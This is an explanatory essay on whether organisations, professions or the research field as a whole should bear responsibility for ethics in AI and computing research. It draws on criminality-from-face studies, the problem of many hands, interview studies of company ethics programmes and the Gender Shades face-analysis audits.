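# Organisational, professional and field-wide responsibility for ethics in AI and computing research

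## What is the dispute about, and what are the three positions?

Research in artificial intelligence (AI) and computing can harm people who had no part in it. A faulty program may lead the police to the wrong person, and a published method may help a stranger do damage. People who want to prevent such harm disagree about where the main responsibility should lie. Some place it with the organisation that does the work, some with the profession and its norms, and others with the field as a whole, through rules and habits that bind everyone in it, such as the conditions that conferences and funders set.

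In Stanford HAI's interview *Rob Reich* (2022), the Stanford political philosopher describes a case on which the answers differ. Someone builds a model that predicts from an image of a person's face how likely that person is to commit a crime. Reich likens this to phrenology, the old practice of reading character from the shape of the skull, and suspects that the builder would lose no professional opportunities over it.

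Researchers had already built such models. In 2016 Wu and Zhang trained classifiers on identity photographs of 1,856 people, 730 of whom Chinese police had identified as criminals or wanted suspects, and reported almost 90% accuracy. In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (2016), they wrote that they had started with a hunch that machine learning would refute physiognomy, the belief that faces reveal character. Hashemi and Hall reported 97% accuracy in a 2020 journal article.

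These figures are not evidence that the idea works. *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (2020), by Bowyer, King and colleagues, explains that every "criminal" image in Hashemi and Hall's data was a scan of a printed mugshot, while every "non-criminal" image was a photograph of a live person from one of five other collections. A network could score well just by telling the two kinds of picture apart. In addition, a mugshot records an arrest, not a conviction. Bowyer and colleagues think the project would fail even with better data, because neither a crime nor a conviction changes a person's face. Later in 2020, Hashemi and Hall withdrew their article for a different reason, stated in their *Retraction Note* (2020). They had not sought approval from their ethics committee before using human biometric data.

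The same year, Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced that its researchers' software could predict criminality from a picture of a face with 80% accuracy and "no racial bias", and would help law enforcement. It said Springer Nature would publish their paper in a book. According to Filter's *Abolitionist Scientists Challenge Crime Prediction Software Research*, the Coalition for Critical Technology published an open letter of protest on 23 June. The signatories wanted Springer to drop the paper, condemn the method and publish nothing similar again. Vice's *Over 1000 AI Experts Condemn Racist Algorithms That Claim to Predict Crime* put their number at over 1,000, and MyJoyOnline's *Facial recognition to predict criminals sparks row over AI bias* at 1,700.

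Springer replied that it had already rejected the paper after peer review. According to MIT Technology Review's *AI researchers say scientific publishers help perpetuate racist algorithms* (2020), Springer said the editor made the decision on 16 June and the authors were notified on 22 June, the day before the letter. If those dates are right, peer review, rather than the protest, stopped the paper. The university took down its press release at the researchers' request and said that staff research does not necessarily reflect its views.

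### The three positions and their sanctions

One position is *organisation-level responsibility*, the view that a company, university or laboratory should answer for the ethics of its own work through its own rules, staff and reviews. On this view, Harrisburg University should have stopped the Harrisburg project. It could have reviewed the project before it began, or at least before the press release went out. An employer has strong sanctions, because it can dismiss a researcher, end a project or block a release, but it has no such power over anyone else's staff. In June 2020 IBM said that it would stop developing and selling face recognition for police use, and Amazon suspended police use of its own system for a year. When Vice asked 45 other companies whether they would stop selling the technology to the police, most did not answer.

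A second answer is that the profession is responsible. *Professional norms* are standards that apply to everyone in an occupation, whoever employs them. A programmer who accepted a norm against predicting crime from faces would refuse that work both at Harrisburg and at a start-up the following year. Professional societies often set out these norms in a *code of ethics*, a statement of members' duties that may or may not carry penalties. The heaviest professional sanction is losing the licence legally required to practise. Doctors face that risk, but AI researchers generally do not, because they need no licence to work.

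That leaves expulsion from a professional society. The most prominent one in computing is the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), founded in 1947, with about 110,000 members. Under its enforcement procedures as of August 2022, the ACM could send a member who broke its code a letter of admonishment, temporarily bar them from conferences, forbid them to publish in some or all ACM outlets, or expel them. The procedures covered only members of the ACM or its special interest groups, and an expelled member could still work in computing.

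Those who favour *field-level change* want to alter the rules, incentives or habits that apply to everyone who works or publishes in a research field. In machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, the obvious place to do this is the conference, where volunteers from the field review submitted papers and the organisers publish the accepted ones in the proceedings. Acceptance at a leading conference such as NeurIPS counts heavily when a researcher looks for a job or a grant, so organisers can influence researchers by withholding it. *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (Srikumar et al., 2022) takes this position. It calls for conferences and journals to coordinate their ethics reviews, and for more research on what such reviews achieve and more experiments with the process.

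A field can sanction researchers by rejecting their papers, withdrawing their funding, or ostracising them, which means that colleagues stop inviting, citing or working with them. Biologists ostracised a scientist who broke their moratorium on editing human embryos. A conference can reject a paper even if its author belongs to no professional society and has an employer with no ethics rules, but it has much less influence over a company that does not need to publish.

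Professional norms and field-level rules overlap, and writers often confuse them. The ACM is a professional society that also publishes more than 50 journals, so when it bans a member from publishing in them, it uses a field-level sanction to enforce a professional code. One way to distinguish the two is to ask why a rule applies to a given person. A professional norm applies at all times and in every job because of the person's occupation, whereas a conference rule applies only because they chose to submit a paper there, and lapses if they take the paper elsewhere.

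### Research and product development

Which sanctions have any force also depends on whether the work is research or product development. Research aims to produce knowledge that others can check and build on, usually in a paper, sometimes with code and data. Product development aims to make something for customers to use. Conference reviewers see papers but have no say over product launches, and a product team may never write a paper.

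In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* (2022), Liang, Bommasani, Reich and a fourth author tried to keep the two separate. They discussed when outside researchers should get access to the models, code and data for foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. They did not address release to customers. They still counted a published paper as a form of release. A well-funded group could rebuild a model from a sufficiently detailed paper and misuse it, though in practice most papers leave out too much detail.

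Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general models, make research hard to separate from product development because they use the same model for both. A company can describe a model in a paper, sell access to it through an online interface, and let academics study it through that interface. Companies also differed in what they released. Liang and colleagues noted that in 2022 OpenAI offered the general public access only through such an interface, while Google and its laboratory DeepMind had released only papers about their largest models.

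Some of these companies began as research laboratories. *Companies Committed to Responsible AI* (De Laat, 2021) surveyed 24 AI companies that had publicly committed themselves to ethical principles. It left out OpenAI because the laboratory had gone commercial only with the launch of its language model GPT-3 in June 2020, and it listed DeepMind separately from Google because DeepMind still had considerable independence as a research laboratory. When work is both research and a commercial product, the conference has limited power over it, because the company can sell the model even if the conference rejects the paper. The company's own reviewers are in a position to examine both the paper and the model, although they work for the company.

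University work can also be mixed. The Harrisburg researchers had written a conference paper, and their university was already advertising the software as a tool for the police.

### How computing ethics began

The early arguments about ethics in computing were mostly about the personal ethics of people who worked with computers (Müller, *The History of Digital Ethics*, 2022). A computer scientist was then an expert, rather like a doctor or a mechanical engineer, and it was an open question whether this new occupation needed its own ethics. Many practitioners thought it did not, because they considered their technology neutral and their aims good.

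The American Institute of Electrical Engineers had already adopted principles of professional conduct in 1912. It was a forerunner of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international society to which many computing researchers belong. But the American electrical and telephone industries won an exemption from the rule that engineers must be licensed. Müller suggests that this exemption may have had a lasting effect on computer science, whose practitioners do not usually regard their field as a branch of engineering or themselves as bound by the engineer's ethos.

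The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics* traces computer ethics to the mid-1940s, before any computing society had a code. Soon afterwards, the mathematician Norbert Wiener was warning that people might use the new machines to control whole populations. The ACM adopted its first *Guidelines for Professional Conduct in Information Processing* in 1966. Wiener was worried about society at large, whereas the codes dealt with members' conduct at work.

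Donn Parker did much to promote codes of ethics in computing. He collected cases of computer crime and other misconduct in the 1960s and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, remarked that people who entered the computer centre seemed to have "left their ethics at the door". He published a set of rules in the ACM's magazine in 1968, then led the work on a fuller code, which the ACM lists under 1972 and the encyclopedia under 1973. The ACM replaced that code in 1992 and again in 2018. According to *Making a Positive Impact* (2016), the 1992 revision moved the ACM away from monitoring its members' behaviour and towards teaching them ethical principles and helping them make decisions.

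*Codes of Ethics*, a textbook appendix, cites a 1990 comparison by C. Dianne Martin and David H. Martin, which found seven themes shared by the codes of the ACM, the IEEE and the Data Processing Management Association. The themes included personal integrity, responsibility for one's work, and public safety. The codes mostly left out employers. The drafters of the 1992 ACM code acknowledged in a background note, preserved in ACM's *General Moral Imperatives*, that most professional codes neglect the obligations of organisations, perhaps because their writers take the point of view of the individual member. The ACM responded by adding a section on organisations, but it still assigned the duties to individuals, namely the members who lead them.

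Appeals to the individual researcher continue. In *A Pledge for Scientists* (2026), Rieck proposes that researchers take a pledge, on the model of the Order of the Engineer, an American engineers' association. The proposal responds to overloaded conferences and irresponsible use of AI by their participants. Rieck concedes that the idea may be naive.

### Reich's argument about company standards

Reich does not object to companies' codes of conduct, but says in the 2022 interview that they achieve little by themselves.

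1. A company's code binds only that company.
2. Other companies and researchers carry on with the practices that the code forbids.
3. Society therefore gains little from the code.
4. This changes only if the company's practices spread, and become either the practice of the whole industry or professional norms for all responsible researchers, wherever they work.

The first step needs almost no evidence, since an employer's rules do not apply to other employers' staff. The second step makes two empirical claims. One is that others do what the company forbids, which is easy to establish for predicting crime from faces, because at least three groups attempted it between 2016 and 2020. The other is that their work makes up for whatever the company has declined to do. Testing this claim would require knowing how much of the practice would have occurred if the company had not held back.

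The importance of the second claim depends on which version of the third step Reich means, and the interview contains both. The milder version is that company standards "don't amount to much". The stronger version is that society is "no better off" for them, which follows only if others cause all the harm the company avoided. The fourth step is also empirical, since one can observe whether, and how often, company practices spread.

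Reich also makes a factual claim about the field today, that AI researchers face no professional penalty for work of this kind. Reich bases this on personal experience, because almost nobody Reich asks can name an AI scientist whom colleagues ostracised over a model. By 2022 Hashemi and Hall had lost a publication and the Harrisburg group had failed to get its paper published. The news reports on Harrisburg mention no penalty for the researchers themselves.

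Reich wants prominent AI scientists to speak up for a shared code, and wants some equivalent of the committees that approve research on human subjects. Reich also wants outside auditors and civil-society groups to hold companies to account. The Bulwark's *How AI Is Being Transformed by ‘Foundation Models’* reports that Reich, at a Stanford conference that spring, called government regulation premature because nobody had yet done the ethical thinking that good rules would need. Powerful tools would also be in wide use before any law took effect, and peer norms could fill the gap until then.

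Liang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the release of foundation models by a different argument. They think it is a mistake for each developer to set its release policy alone, because one developer's dangerous release can do great harm however careful the rest are, and because developers who do not share what they learn will each have to discover the same harms again. They also point to a *collective action problem*, in which all would gain if all held back, but each expects to do better by not holding back. Developers have strong economic reasons to move quickly, so they tend to spend too little on responsible AI.

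The collective action problem often appears together with Reich's argument, but the two are different. The collective action problem is about why a company might not adopt good standards in the first place. Reich's argument concerns a company that has already adopted them, and would apply even if those standards cost it nothing.

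## Who is responsible when no one person controls the result?

All three positions assume that someone can be held responsible for a harm, or for preventing it. With AI systems, it is often difficult to say who that is. Hundreds of people in several organisations may have worked on a system, and perhaps none of them intended the harm, controlled the whole system or knew enough to foresee what it would do. The *problem of many hands* is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for a result to which many people each contributed a little.

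The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), which is about governments. He pointed out that so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the whole group. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to judge each official separately, by asking whether that person helped to cause the outcome and acted knowingly and freely.

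Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, applies these tests to large organisations. Normally, a person counts as causing an outcome if it would not have happened without them. But staff in an organisation are replaceable, so they can often say truthfully, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If that excuse clears one person, it also clears every possible replacement, and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it had nobody else been ready to do the same.

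Reich argues that a company's good standards achieve little because others carry on, but this does not excuse a company that drops them. On Thompson's test, the company still causes the harm it does, even if a competitor would otherwise have done it.

Thompson also holds executives responsible for a subordinate's mistake they did not specifically foresee if mistakes of that kind were likely, as when a company rewards a drilling crew for speed and the crew skips a safety check. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked all their options. Thompson concedes that the method has a limit, because the damage from an oil spill or a financial crisis can be far greater than the sum of everyone's individual faults.

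In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of "many hands" to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that injured or killed patients in six accidents. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), a reassessment that Nissenbaum co-wrote, explains that she found many hands at several levels. No one in a software company makes all the decisions, separate teams write separate parts, the finished program depends on other programs, and the fault may lie in the hardware. Machine learning adds another level, because developers often start from a model that another company has already trained, and many people contributed to that model too.

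Nissenbaum described three further barriers to accountability:

- *Bugs.* Programmers treat errors as an unavoidable feature of software, so nobody has to answer for them. Machine learning makes this more plausible, because statistical models always make some mistakes. If a skin cancer detector is 94% accurate, as its developers promised, they can describe each missed cancer as expected. But people decided that 94% was good enough.
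- *Blaming the computer.* Once people have found a computer error behind an injury, they tend to look less hard for human failings. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting.
- *Ownership without liability.* Software companies claim strong property rights over their products, while their terms of service deny liability for what the products do.

Researchers still disagree about how deep these problems go. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes nine conditions under which, it argues, people cannot achieve accountability for AI. One arises within a single organisation, when so many teams and levels of management share a task that no one person is answerable for it. Naming the company as responsible therefore does not solve the problem. Cooper and colleagues are more hopeful, and regard tracing a harm back through reused models as a technical challenge that researchers can meet.

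### Four meanings of responsibility

The question is difficult partly because "responsible" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the concept overlaps with causality, blameworthiness, liability and the duties of a role. Calling someone responsible for a harm may mean that they caused it, deserve blame for it, had a duty to prevent it, or owe the victim repair.

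A person or organisation can have one of these kinds of responsibility without the others. A driver whose well-maintained brakes suddenly fail causes a crash but does not deserve blame. A mechanic who notices worn brakes has a duty to speak up, even if no accident has happened. An insurer may owe the victim money without having done anything wrong.

The law sometimes deliberately separates compensation from blame. Under strict liability, a party must compensate the victim even if nobody can show that it was at fault. Cooper and colleagues favour this for some harms to which many people contribute, and would place the liability on whoever is best able to prevent them. Victims would no longer bear losses caused by bad luck, and the liable party would have a reason to take great care.

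The three positions often concern different meanings of responsibility. Responsibility for repair falls most naturally on organisations, because a company has money and a victim can sue it. Professional norms are most useful for deciding blame, because they set a standard for judging one person's conduct. Field-level change is almost entirely about prevention. A conference can impose a rule before any harm occurs and without accusing anyone, but a research field has no money of its own to compensate victims.

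So people who seem to disagree about who is responsible may both be right. One may say that the company is responsible for a wrongful arrest, meaning that it should pay damages, and another that the field is responsible, meaning that it should change its rules. These positions conflict only over the duty to prevent harm, which depends on who can prevent it most effectively. Reich's argument is about this duty.

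### From a dataset to an arrest

An invented example shows how the meanings differ. Suppose a research group collects a million photographs of faces from public web pages and offers them as a free dataset. Most of the people in them have light skin. A university laboratory trains a face recognition model on the dataset and publishes the model. A company downloads the model, fine-tunes it (trains it further on a smaller set of its own images) and sells it as a tool for identifying suspects. A police force then runs a blurred picture from a shop camera through the tool. The tool returns the name of an innocent dark-skinned person, and officers arrest that person without looking for other evidence.

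| Party | What it knew | What it could have changed | Duty that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of the dataset | Where the photographs came from and which groups were scarce | The mix of faces, the documentation and the licence | Describe the gaps and warn against unsuitable uses |
| University laboratory | The model's error rates for each group, if it measured them | Whether and how to release the model | Measure and publish the error rates, and consider misuse before release |
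| Company | Who the customer was and what the tool was for | The testing, the warnings, the contract and the sale itself | Test the tool on poor images, pass on its limits, and help compensate victims |
| Police force | That the picture was poor and that there was no other evidence | The decision to arrest | Require other evidence before an arrest, and compensate the person |

All four helped to cause this arrest, but not all of them are necessarily to blame. The officers are at fault for relying on the match alone, unless they were trained to treat a match as enough. In that case, whoever approved the training bears much of the blame. The company is at fault if it knew about the errors and kept quiet. A laboratory that published its error rates prominently may deserve no blame.

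Whether a laboratory was negligent in not testing by skin colour depends largely on what other laboratories were doing. Cooper and colleagues note that, as tools improve and norms change, a bug once seen as "inevitable" can come to count as sloppy work for which programmers must answer. If conferences make testing by skin colour routine, a laboratory that skips it can no longer plead ignorance. Common practice in the field thus becomes the standard for judging an individual or an organisation.

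The police may also have known less than they needed to. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the final user of a system may be unaware of its risks. Suppliers may withhold what they know, probably for commercial reasons. They may not realise that they have created a risk, or the risk may come from a combination of parts, as when a model that works well on clear portraits is used with a cheap camera. The paper argues that the user should still bear the main responsibility, but that regulators should recognise the share that belongs to developers and other suppliers.

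Thompson's advice to describe outcomes precisely helps here. No single party is fully responsible for the arrest, but the company is responsible for not testing the tool on blurred pictures, and the police are responsible for not looking for other evidence.

The person who spent a night in a cell should not have to work out who is responsible. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in AI supply chains, the networks of organisations that provide one another with data, models and tools. Few of these organisations keep thorough records, so each can plausibly blame another. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, the chains also keep changing and increasingly depend on a few providers that may become too big to fail. A strict liability rule could let the victim claim from the police or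 the company, and leave those two to dispute how much each should pay.

The example also shows the limits of each kind of rule. A conference could have required the laboratory to report its error rates, but it has no authority over police procedure. The university could have reviewed the release, but it could not have recalled the model afterwards. For freely available models in particular, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) suggests that policymakers consider how a system enters public use when deciding who must deal with its harms.

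### Can a whole group be responsible?

Some philosophers think dividing up the blame this way misses something. In *Faultless Responsibility* (2016), Luciano Floridi considers harms that arise from many actions that are each morally neutral. Using strict liability as his model, he proposes that everyone who causally contributed should be fully responsible, whatever they intended, unless there is good reason to exempt them. In the case of the arrest, this would give all four parties a reason to find out what the others were doing. The drawback is that the makers of the dataset would start out as responsible as the police.

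Another argument is that a group can itself be an agent. Philip Pettit argued in 2007 that a group may be morally responsible for an outcome when none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009) discuss this possibility as the "problem of no hands" in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*. A committee vote shows how it might happen. A company might let its three reviewers release a model only if the data are lawful, the model is accurate enough and the customer is trustworthy. The reviewers vote on each condition separately.

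| | Data lawful? | Accurate enough? | Customer trustworthy? | Own view on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | No | Yes | Yes | Against |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | Yes | Against |
| Reviewer C | Yes | Yes | No | Against |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Conditions met, so release |

Suppose three reviewers vote separately on each condition for releasing a model. Every condition passes by two votes to one, so the company releases the model, although all three reviewers think it should not. If the model does harm, each can truthfully say they were against releasing it. Braham and van Hees think philosophers have been too quick to conclude from such cases that individual responsibility falls short. Here, the reviewers are at least answerable for accepting a voting rule that could produce this result and for not holding a final vote.

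Group agency fits companies and universities better than research fields. A company has procedures for making decisions in its own name, so people can demand an explanation from it. Machine learning as a whole has no such procedures, though its conferences and professional societies do. Writers who hold "the field" responsible are therefore clearer when they name the bodies that could act.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* discusses critics' worry that blaming a group is unjust to members who did nothing to cause the harm. Critics also worry that blaming the group lets the guilty members escape blame. Thompson's example is the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, which interviewed hundreds of people about why the US government had not prevented them but deliberately avoided blaming individuals. One of its chairs later said that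 a list of culprits would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson understands the political reasons, but thinks that a report which ignores individual responsibility is a poor guide for later decision-makers.

The usual answer is that people can share responsibility unequally. Writing about sweatshops in 2006, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that everyone connected to an injustice has a duty to help change the conditions behind it, but that the duty varies with factors such as power and privilege. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* similarly divides responsibility by contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Those who benefit most might also be expected to do more.

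This answers much of the objection, because it assigns far heavier duties to a conference chair than to a first-year doctoral student. But it does not settle every case. In the arrest example, the police had the most control, the company probably made the most money, and the makers of the dataset knew the most about its gaps. Someone still has to decide how much each criterion should count.

Thompson would settle who is responsible in advance by appointing particular people to watch for faults in how an organisation works and to correct them or recommend changes. If they neglect this duty, everyone will know whom to blame. They need both independence and detailed knowledge of the organisation, but the two conflict because much of that knowledge comes from being close to colleagues.

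### How practitioners assign responsibility

Sharing duties works only if people accept their share. Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, interviewed 21 people who developed AI in Australia, seven each from universities, the public sector and private companies. Their projects ranged from government chatbots to autonomous weapons. All considered ethics a critical part of their work, but they assigned most of the responsibility for it to others.

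Participants described a sequence in which laws, employers and clients set the limits, practitioners do the technical work within them, and users and machines determine what happens afterwards. One participant relied on the standards of a "highly, highly ethical company" but could not remember what its motto stood for. Another said that clients never raised accountability, because they did not understand the algorithms. Participants did accept some responsibility for technical choices, and several worried about the effects.

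Orr and Davis see two imbalances behind this. Clients have power over a project but little technical knowledge, while practitioners have the knowledge but less power. This makes it hard to apply Thompson's approach, which asks whether a person acted both knowingly and freely, because clients can plead ignorance, practitioners can plead lack of control, and both may be partly right.

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents. The engineers readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but nearly always thought that someone elsewhere in the supply chain should deal with it. Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts that programmers can use without knowing how they work inside. They argue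 that engineers think about people in the same way, and treat anything outside their own part of the work as outside their responsibility.

Engineers at every point in the chain distanced themselves from how their work was used. One, whose tools had many possible uses, compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machines whose customer uses them to make gun barrels. Another, who had assembled a translation demonstration from existing parts, did not take full responsibility for the framework he had used and left any bias for the client deploying the service to deal with. A third, who built virtual reality software for defence companies, was much closer to the final use but was glad that programme managers kept him away from customers.

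Some engineers did act outside their own part of the work. One team supplied tools for face detection, which finds a face in a picture. The team removed components that would have made it too easy to adapt the tools for face recognition, which identifies the person. Anyone could still train a recognition model, but it took more work. The laboratory in the arrest example could have taken a similar step. A client of another company wanted to track the movements of garment workers, and an engineer at the company saw from the videos that the workers worked from six in the morning until nine at night. Her team gave the project low priority until the client left.

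These two studies cover only 48 people, most of them men, and all of them willing to talk about ethics. Interviews also record how people explain their duties, not how they behave or how much harm results. Neither study compared modular projects with others, so they do not show that modularity causes the attitude. Profit is another possible cause, and one engineer feared that bringing up ethics would drive customers away. However, the same pattern appeared in two different samples, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) still cites Widder and Nafus for the idea that modularity spreads responsibility thinly.

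Nor are the engineers simply making excuses. Widder and Nafus criticise ethics checklists for assuming that an engineer can see and control the whole chain. They set out three alternatives:

1. Companies could keep the division of labour but define each person's ethical tasks more clearly. A model card, a document that describes a model's uses and limits, could travel with the model, and each organisation would add what it knew. This is easy to adopt, but leaves out the people whom the system affects.
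2. Companies could strengthen the links between suppliers and customers. Contracts could require disclosure, and customers could routinely ask how a supplier obtained its data. This makes misuse harder without ruling it out.
3. Developers could give up general-purpose parts and build for one community at a time. One team in North Carolina spent 19 months in weekly meetings with community health workers in order to design a patient intake form. Such work is slow and does not scale.

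Even the easiest of these depends on how much a company values the work. Some of the engineers saw model cards as paperwork they had to get through before a release, and their teams passed the job to contractors.

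## What can one organisation achieve by its own ethics work?

The first argument for holding organisations responsible for ethics is that they control the work. A company decides which projects to fund, which data to train a model on, who works on it and whether to sell it. An engineer who thinks a model needs another month of testing must get a manager's approval.

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, uses this point to argue about whom AI ethics should address. By then at least 84 initiatives had published principles for AI, and many of these read like professional codes for individual developers. Mittelstadt thinks they aim at the wrong target:

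1. Employers limit what developers can do. They press for lower costs and higher profits, and managers want decisions that suit the company.
2. A developer who puts the public first may pay a high personal price, because companies tend to discourage whistleblowing.
3. If the public's safety depends on developers' consciences, it lasts only as long as developers are willing to pay that price.
4. AI ethics must therefore cover the business too, including whether it should sell a product at all and how it makes its money.

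Mittelstadt adds that talk about individual ethics is convenient for companies, since it draws attention to a few bad people and away from business models.

Companies may not use this control well. Mittelstadt points out that a company's main legal duty is to its shareholders, whereas a doctor has a legal duty to the patient, and that a company gives up nothing by signing a code without enforceable duties. He wants binding accountability inside organisations, documentation of models and data, and independent audits.

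### How company programmes work, and where they fail

A full company ethics programme has four steps:

1. The company's leaders adopt principles, such as fairness and privacy.
2. They set up a review body to examine projects against those principles.
3. They appoint specialists, who test models for bias and advise the teams that build products.
4. They give someone the power to delay or block a release when the review finds a serious problem.

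In three interview studies, people who do this work described problems at every step. Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people for *Owning Ethics* (2019), all at technology companies with more than 1,000 employees and sizeable offices in California. Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations, most of them in the United States, for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies.

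Principles are usually too vague to settle a practical question. Two engineers can both call a model fair but mean different things. When one specialist interviewed by Ali and colleagues recommended software for measuring fairness, engineers asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%. There was often no clear answer to such questions in law or in the company's own rules.

Ethics review often comes too late. Product teams tended to consult ethics specialists after training a model and shortly before launch, when any serious change meant missing the deadline. Reviews at the design stage went better because the team could still change direction. Some managers did not consult the specialists at all. A director at a large company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed its fairness team and that ethical problems "rarely surface" at a well-managed company, though academics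 had publicly criticised his company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

The specialists often lack time, money and a secure place in the organisation. Product managers control the budget for collecting better data or relabelling old data, and they are responsible for meeting the launch date. One specialist recalled friendly teams still saying, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed, 14 worked alone on responsible AI, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. At several companies, managers created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to go into use.

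Companies also judge and reward staff by revenue, users and launches, while the benefits of ethics work are hard to measure. An intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged had to prove that it would lose more money without a safeguard than with it. He never saw proof that strong while he was there. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising its teams. Each reorganisation broke up working relationships that specialists relied on, since they usually had no authority over the people they needed to persuade.

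The power to block a release is the rarest part of the programme. A former engineer told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice-president would let the ethics team get in the way of a product launch. Another interviewee, who had started his company's AI ethics work, left because he expected to have to blow the whistle if something went wrong, and nobody had promised him protection. Rakova and colleagues took their early findings to a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed how to improve an imaginary company. One resulting recommendation was to let people at several levels veto a project. The participants chose to attend out of interest in the subject, and nobody tested the proposal.

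Some specialists do get results. One avoids the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offers to help a team make a better product, which everyone can support. Others make their tests so easy to run that teams have little reason to refuse. These approaches work when the ethical fault is also a defect, such as a product failing for some customers. They work less well when the right decision is to drop the feature, and several interviewees had seen such cases.

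These three studies cover 68 people, most of them specialists who would naturally like more authority. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because they had signed non-disclosure agreements. The studies are good evidence of how the work goes from day to day, and the main complaints recur between 2019 and 2023. But none of them measured whether products that went through review did less harm than others, so they cannot show how much harm the programmes prevented.

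### The charge of ethics washing

Critics accuse companies of *ethics washing*, which means trying to look ethical in order to gain trust or avoid regulation, without changing their conduct. Some of the evidence comes from inside the industry. Metcalf and colleagues often heard people at Silicon Valley ethics events describe ethics as self-regulation that would keep the government away, and one engineer admitted that in some cases "the appearance of effort matters more than results". Mittelstadt also warns that companies' pledges give policymakers a reason not to pass new laws.

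Ali and colleagues think the charge is too simple. They prefer an explanation from the study of organisations called *decoupling*, in which daily work diverges from official policy, often without anyone meaning to deceive. A company responds to public criticism by hiring specialists but leaves everyone else's targets unchanged. The specialists then succeed with some teams and fail with others, depending on whom they happen to know. This explanation fits the interviews better than deliberate fraud does, since most product teams were glad to help and some changed their products.

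The remedy depends on the explanation. If a company is pretending, outsiders need to expose or regulate it. If it is sincere but its practice no longer matches its policy, its leaders can give the specialists a budget and some authority, and involve them early in projects. Outsiders can't easily tell the two cases apart, though, and the company's good intentions don't help people harmed by its product.

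Companies reply by pointing to business they have turned down. In April 2019 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had refused to supply face recognition for police cars and body cameras in California because it would have led officers to stop innocent women and members of minorities too often. The specialists defend their own work more modestly. One told Metcalf and colleagues, "it's got some flaws, but you know, at least it's something".

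Smith's example suggests that a reasonable test of a company's ethics work is what the company gave up for it, such as the revenue from a refused sale. Publishing a list of principles costs almost nothing. Outsiders can rarely apply this test because, as Metcalf and colleagues note, companies seldom talk about the products they decided not to launch. A company with a serious programme may therefore have little public evidence of it.

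### The re-audit of face-analysis products

Researchers can measure a company's conduct directly when they can test its products. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that labels a face as male or female. They used photographs of members of parliament, chosen to include many women and many people with darker skin. Their study, *Gender Shades* (2018), named IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. All three products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

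Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The "gap" in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between a product's highest and lowest error rates across groups. In 2018, all five products had their highest error rate for darker-skinned women and their lowest for lighter-skinned men.

| Company | Named in first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
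|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |

The three named companies improved their products quickly. Buolamwini and Gebru had sent them the results in December 2017, two months before the public launch. IBM released a new version 66 days later, and the other two took about six months. Evidently the companies could have reduced the errors earlier if they had looked for them or cared enough about them. Only the companies could retrain the products, which supports the case for organisation-level responsibility. But they acted after outsiders had tested their products and were about to publish the results.

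Raji and Buolamwini think it helped that the first audit named several competitors together, which gave each a reason to keep up with the others. This pressure does not seem to have affected Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named. In August 2018 their gaps were about as large as the named companies' gaps had been the year before, although the press had covered the first audit widely and Kairos had responded to it publicly.

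The comparison is weaker than a proper experiment because nobody assigned companies to the two groups at random. Raji and Buolamwini also had no 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos, so either company may have improved from a worse position. The named companies may have tuned their products to this kind of test. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women in its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM's figure was lower because it counted only answers to which its software assigned a confidence of at least 99%.

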